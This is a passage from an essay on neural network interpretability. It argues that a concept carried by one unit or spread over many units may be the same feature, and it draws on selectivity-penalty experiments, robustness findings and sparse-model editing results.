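These experiments suggest an argument against requiring a feature to be a single unit. Suppose two networks do a task equally well and both use the concept "plural". In the first network, one unit carries the concept. The second network, trained with a different penalty, carries it only in a pattern over 20 units. If a feature must be a single unit, only the first network has a "plural" feature, and whether the feature is real depends on the value of λ.

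Training determines everything that a network represents, so dependence on training is not a problem in itself. A network that has never seen French has no French features, and it also can't read French. In the example, by contrast, the two networks use "plural" for the same purpose and equally well, and differ only in how many units they use for it. Oskin's results support preferring models that keep a concept on one unit, because the concept is easier to find and edit there, but they don't show that the other model lacks the concept.

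In the linear parts of a network, a rotation can move a concept from one coordinate to many without changing any output, so the argument doesn't depend on experiments. The nonlinear function in an MLP rules out such a rotation, so the argument for MLP neurons has to rely on separately trained networks. This evidence is weaker, because two networks that perform equally well may still compute different things.

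### Whether equally good models compute the same thing

Two networks can have similar average scores and still disagree on most images. If each is right about 52% of images, they could both be right about as few as 4% of them. Leavitt and Morcos call networks functionally equivalent if they have different parameters or architectures but give identical outputs across a dataset. The training experiments show only that the networks have similar scores, which is a much weaker condition.

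Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found direct evidence that the selectivity penalty changes what a network computes. They tested ResNet18 on images with naturally occurring distortions. Accuracy was 17% with α = −2 and 13.5% without the penalty, and the advantage remained when they controlled for accuracy on clean images. But the less selective networks did worse on images deliberately altered to fool them. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images can therefore behave differently on distorted or altered ones.

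Another problem with the selectivity experiment is that the argument needs a concept that both networks carry, one locally and the other in a distributed form, and the experiment may not provide one. Leavitt and Morcos found that even the best directions became less selective. This rules out a simple rotation, but it also means that some middle layers may have carried less information about classes instead of spreading it over more units.

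Training can also substantially change the connections between a model's components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparser while preserving its performance. In GPT-2, the sparse circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%. The paper's interpretation is that the computation was reorganised. The two versions could still use the same concepts, since different connections can carry the same information.

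To test the reply, researchers could compare the two models' outputs on each input. Two ordinary models trained from different random starts would show how much disagreement is normal. The inputs should include unfamiliar combinations of concepts, where Oskin expects a penalty on sharing to do harm. Researchers would also need to edit the concept in both models, changing the single unit in one and the pattern in the other, and check whether the same predictions change by similar amounts. If the models passed these tests, a single-unit requirement would track little more than the number of units. A failure might be a reason to say that the models represent different concepts, but researchers would still have to show that it came from the concept rather than from other effects of the penalty.

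Gao and colleagues took a step towards such a test by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" coordinate from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a coordinate for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. So one coordinate in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that can be used to change the dense model's output. However, the sparse model was trained to match the dense one, so the result doesn't show that separately trained models share the concept. Oskin's original and penalised models would provide a stricter test, because neither was trained to imitate the other.
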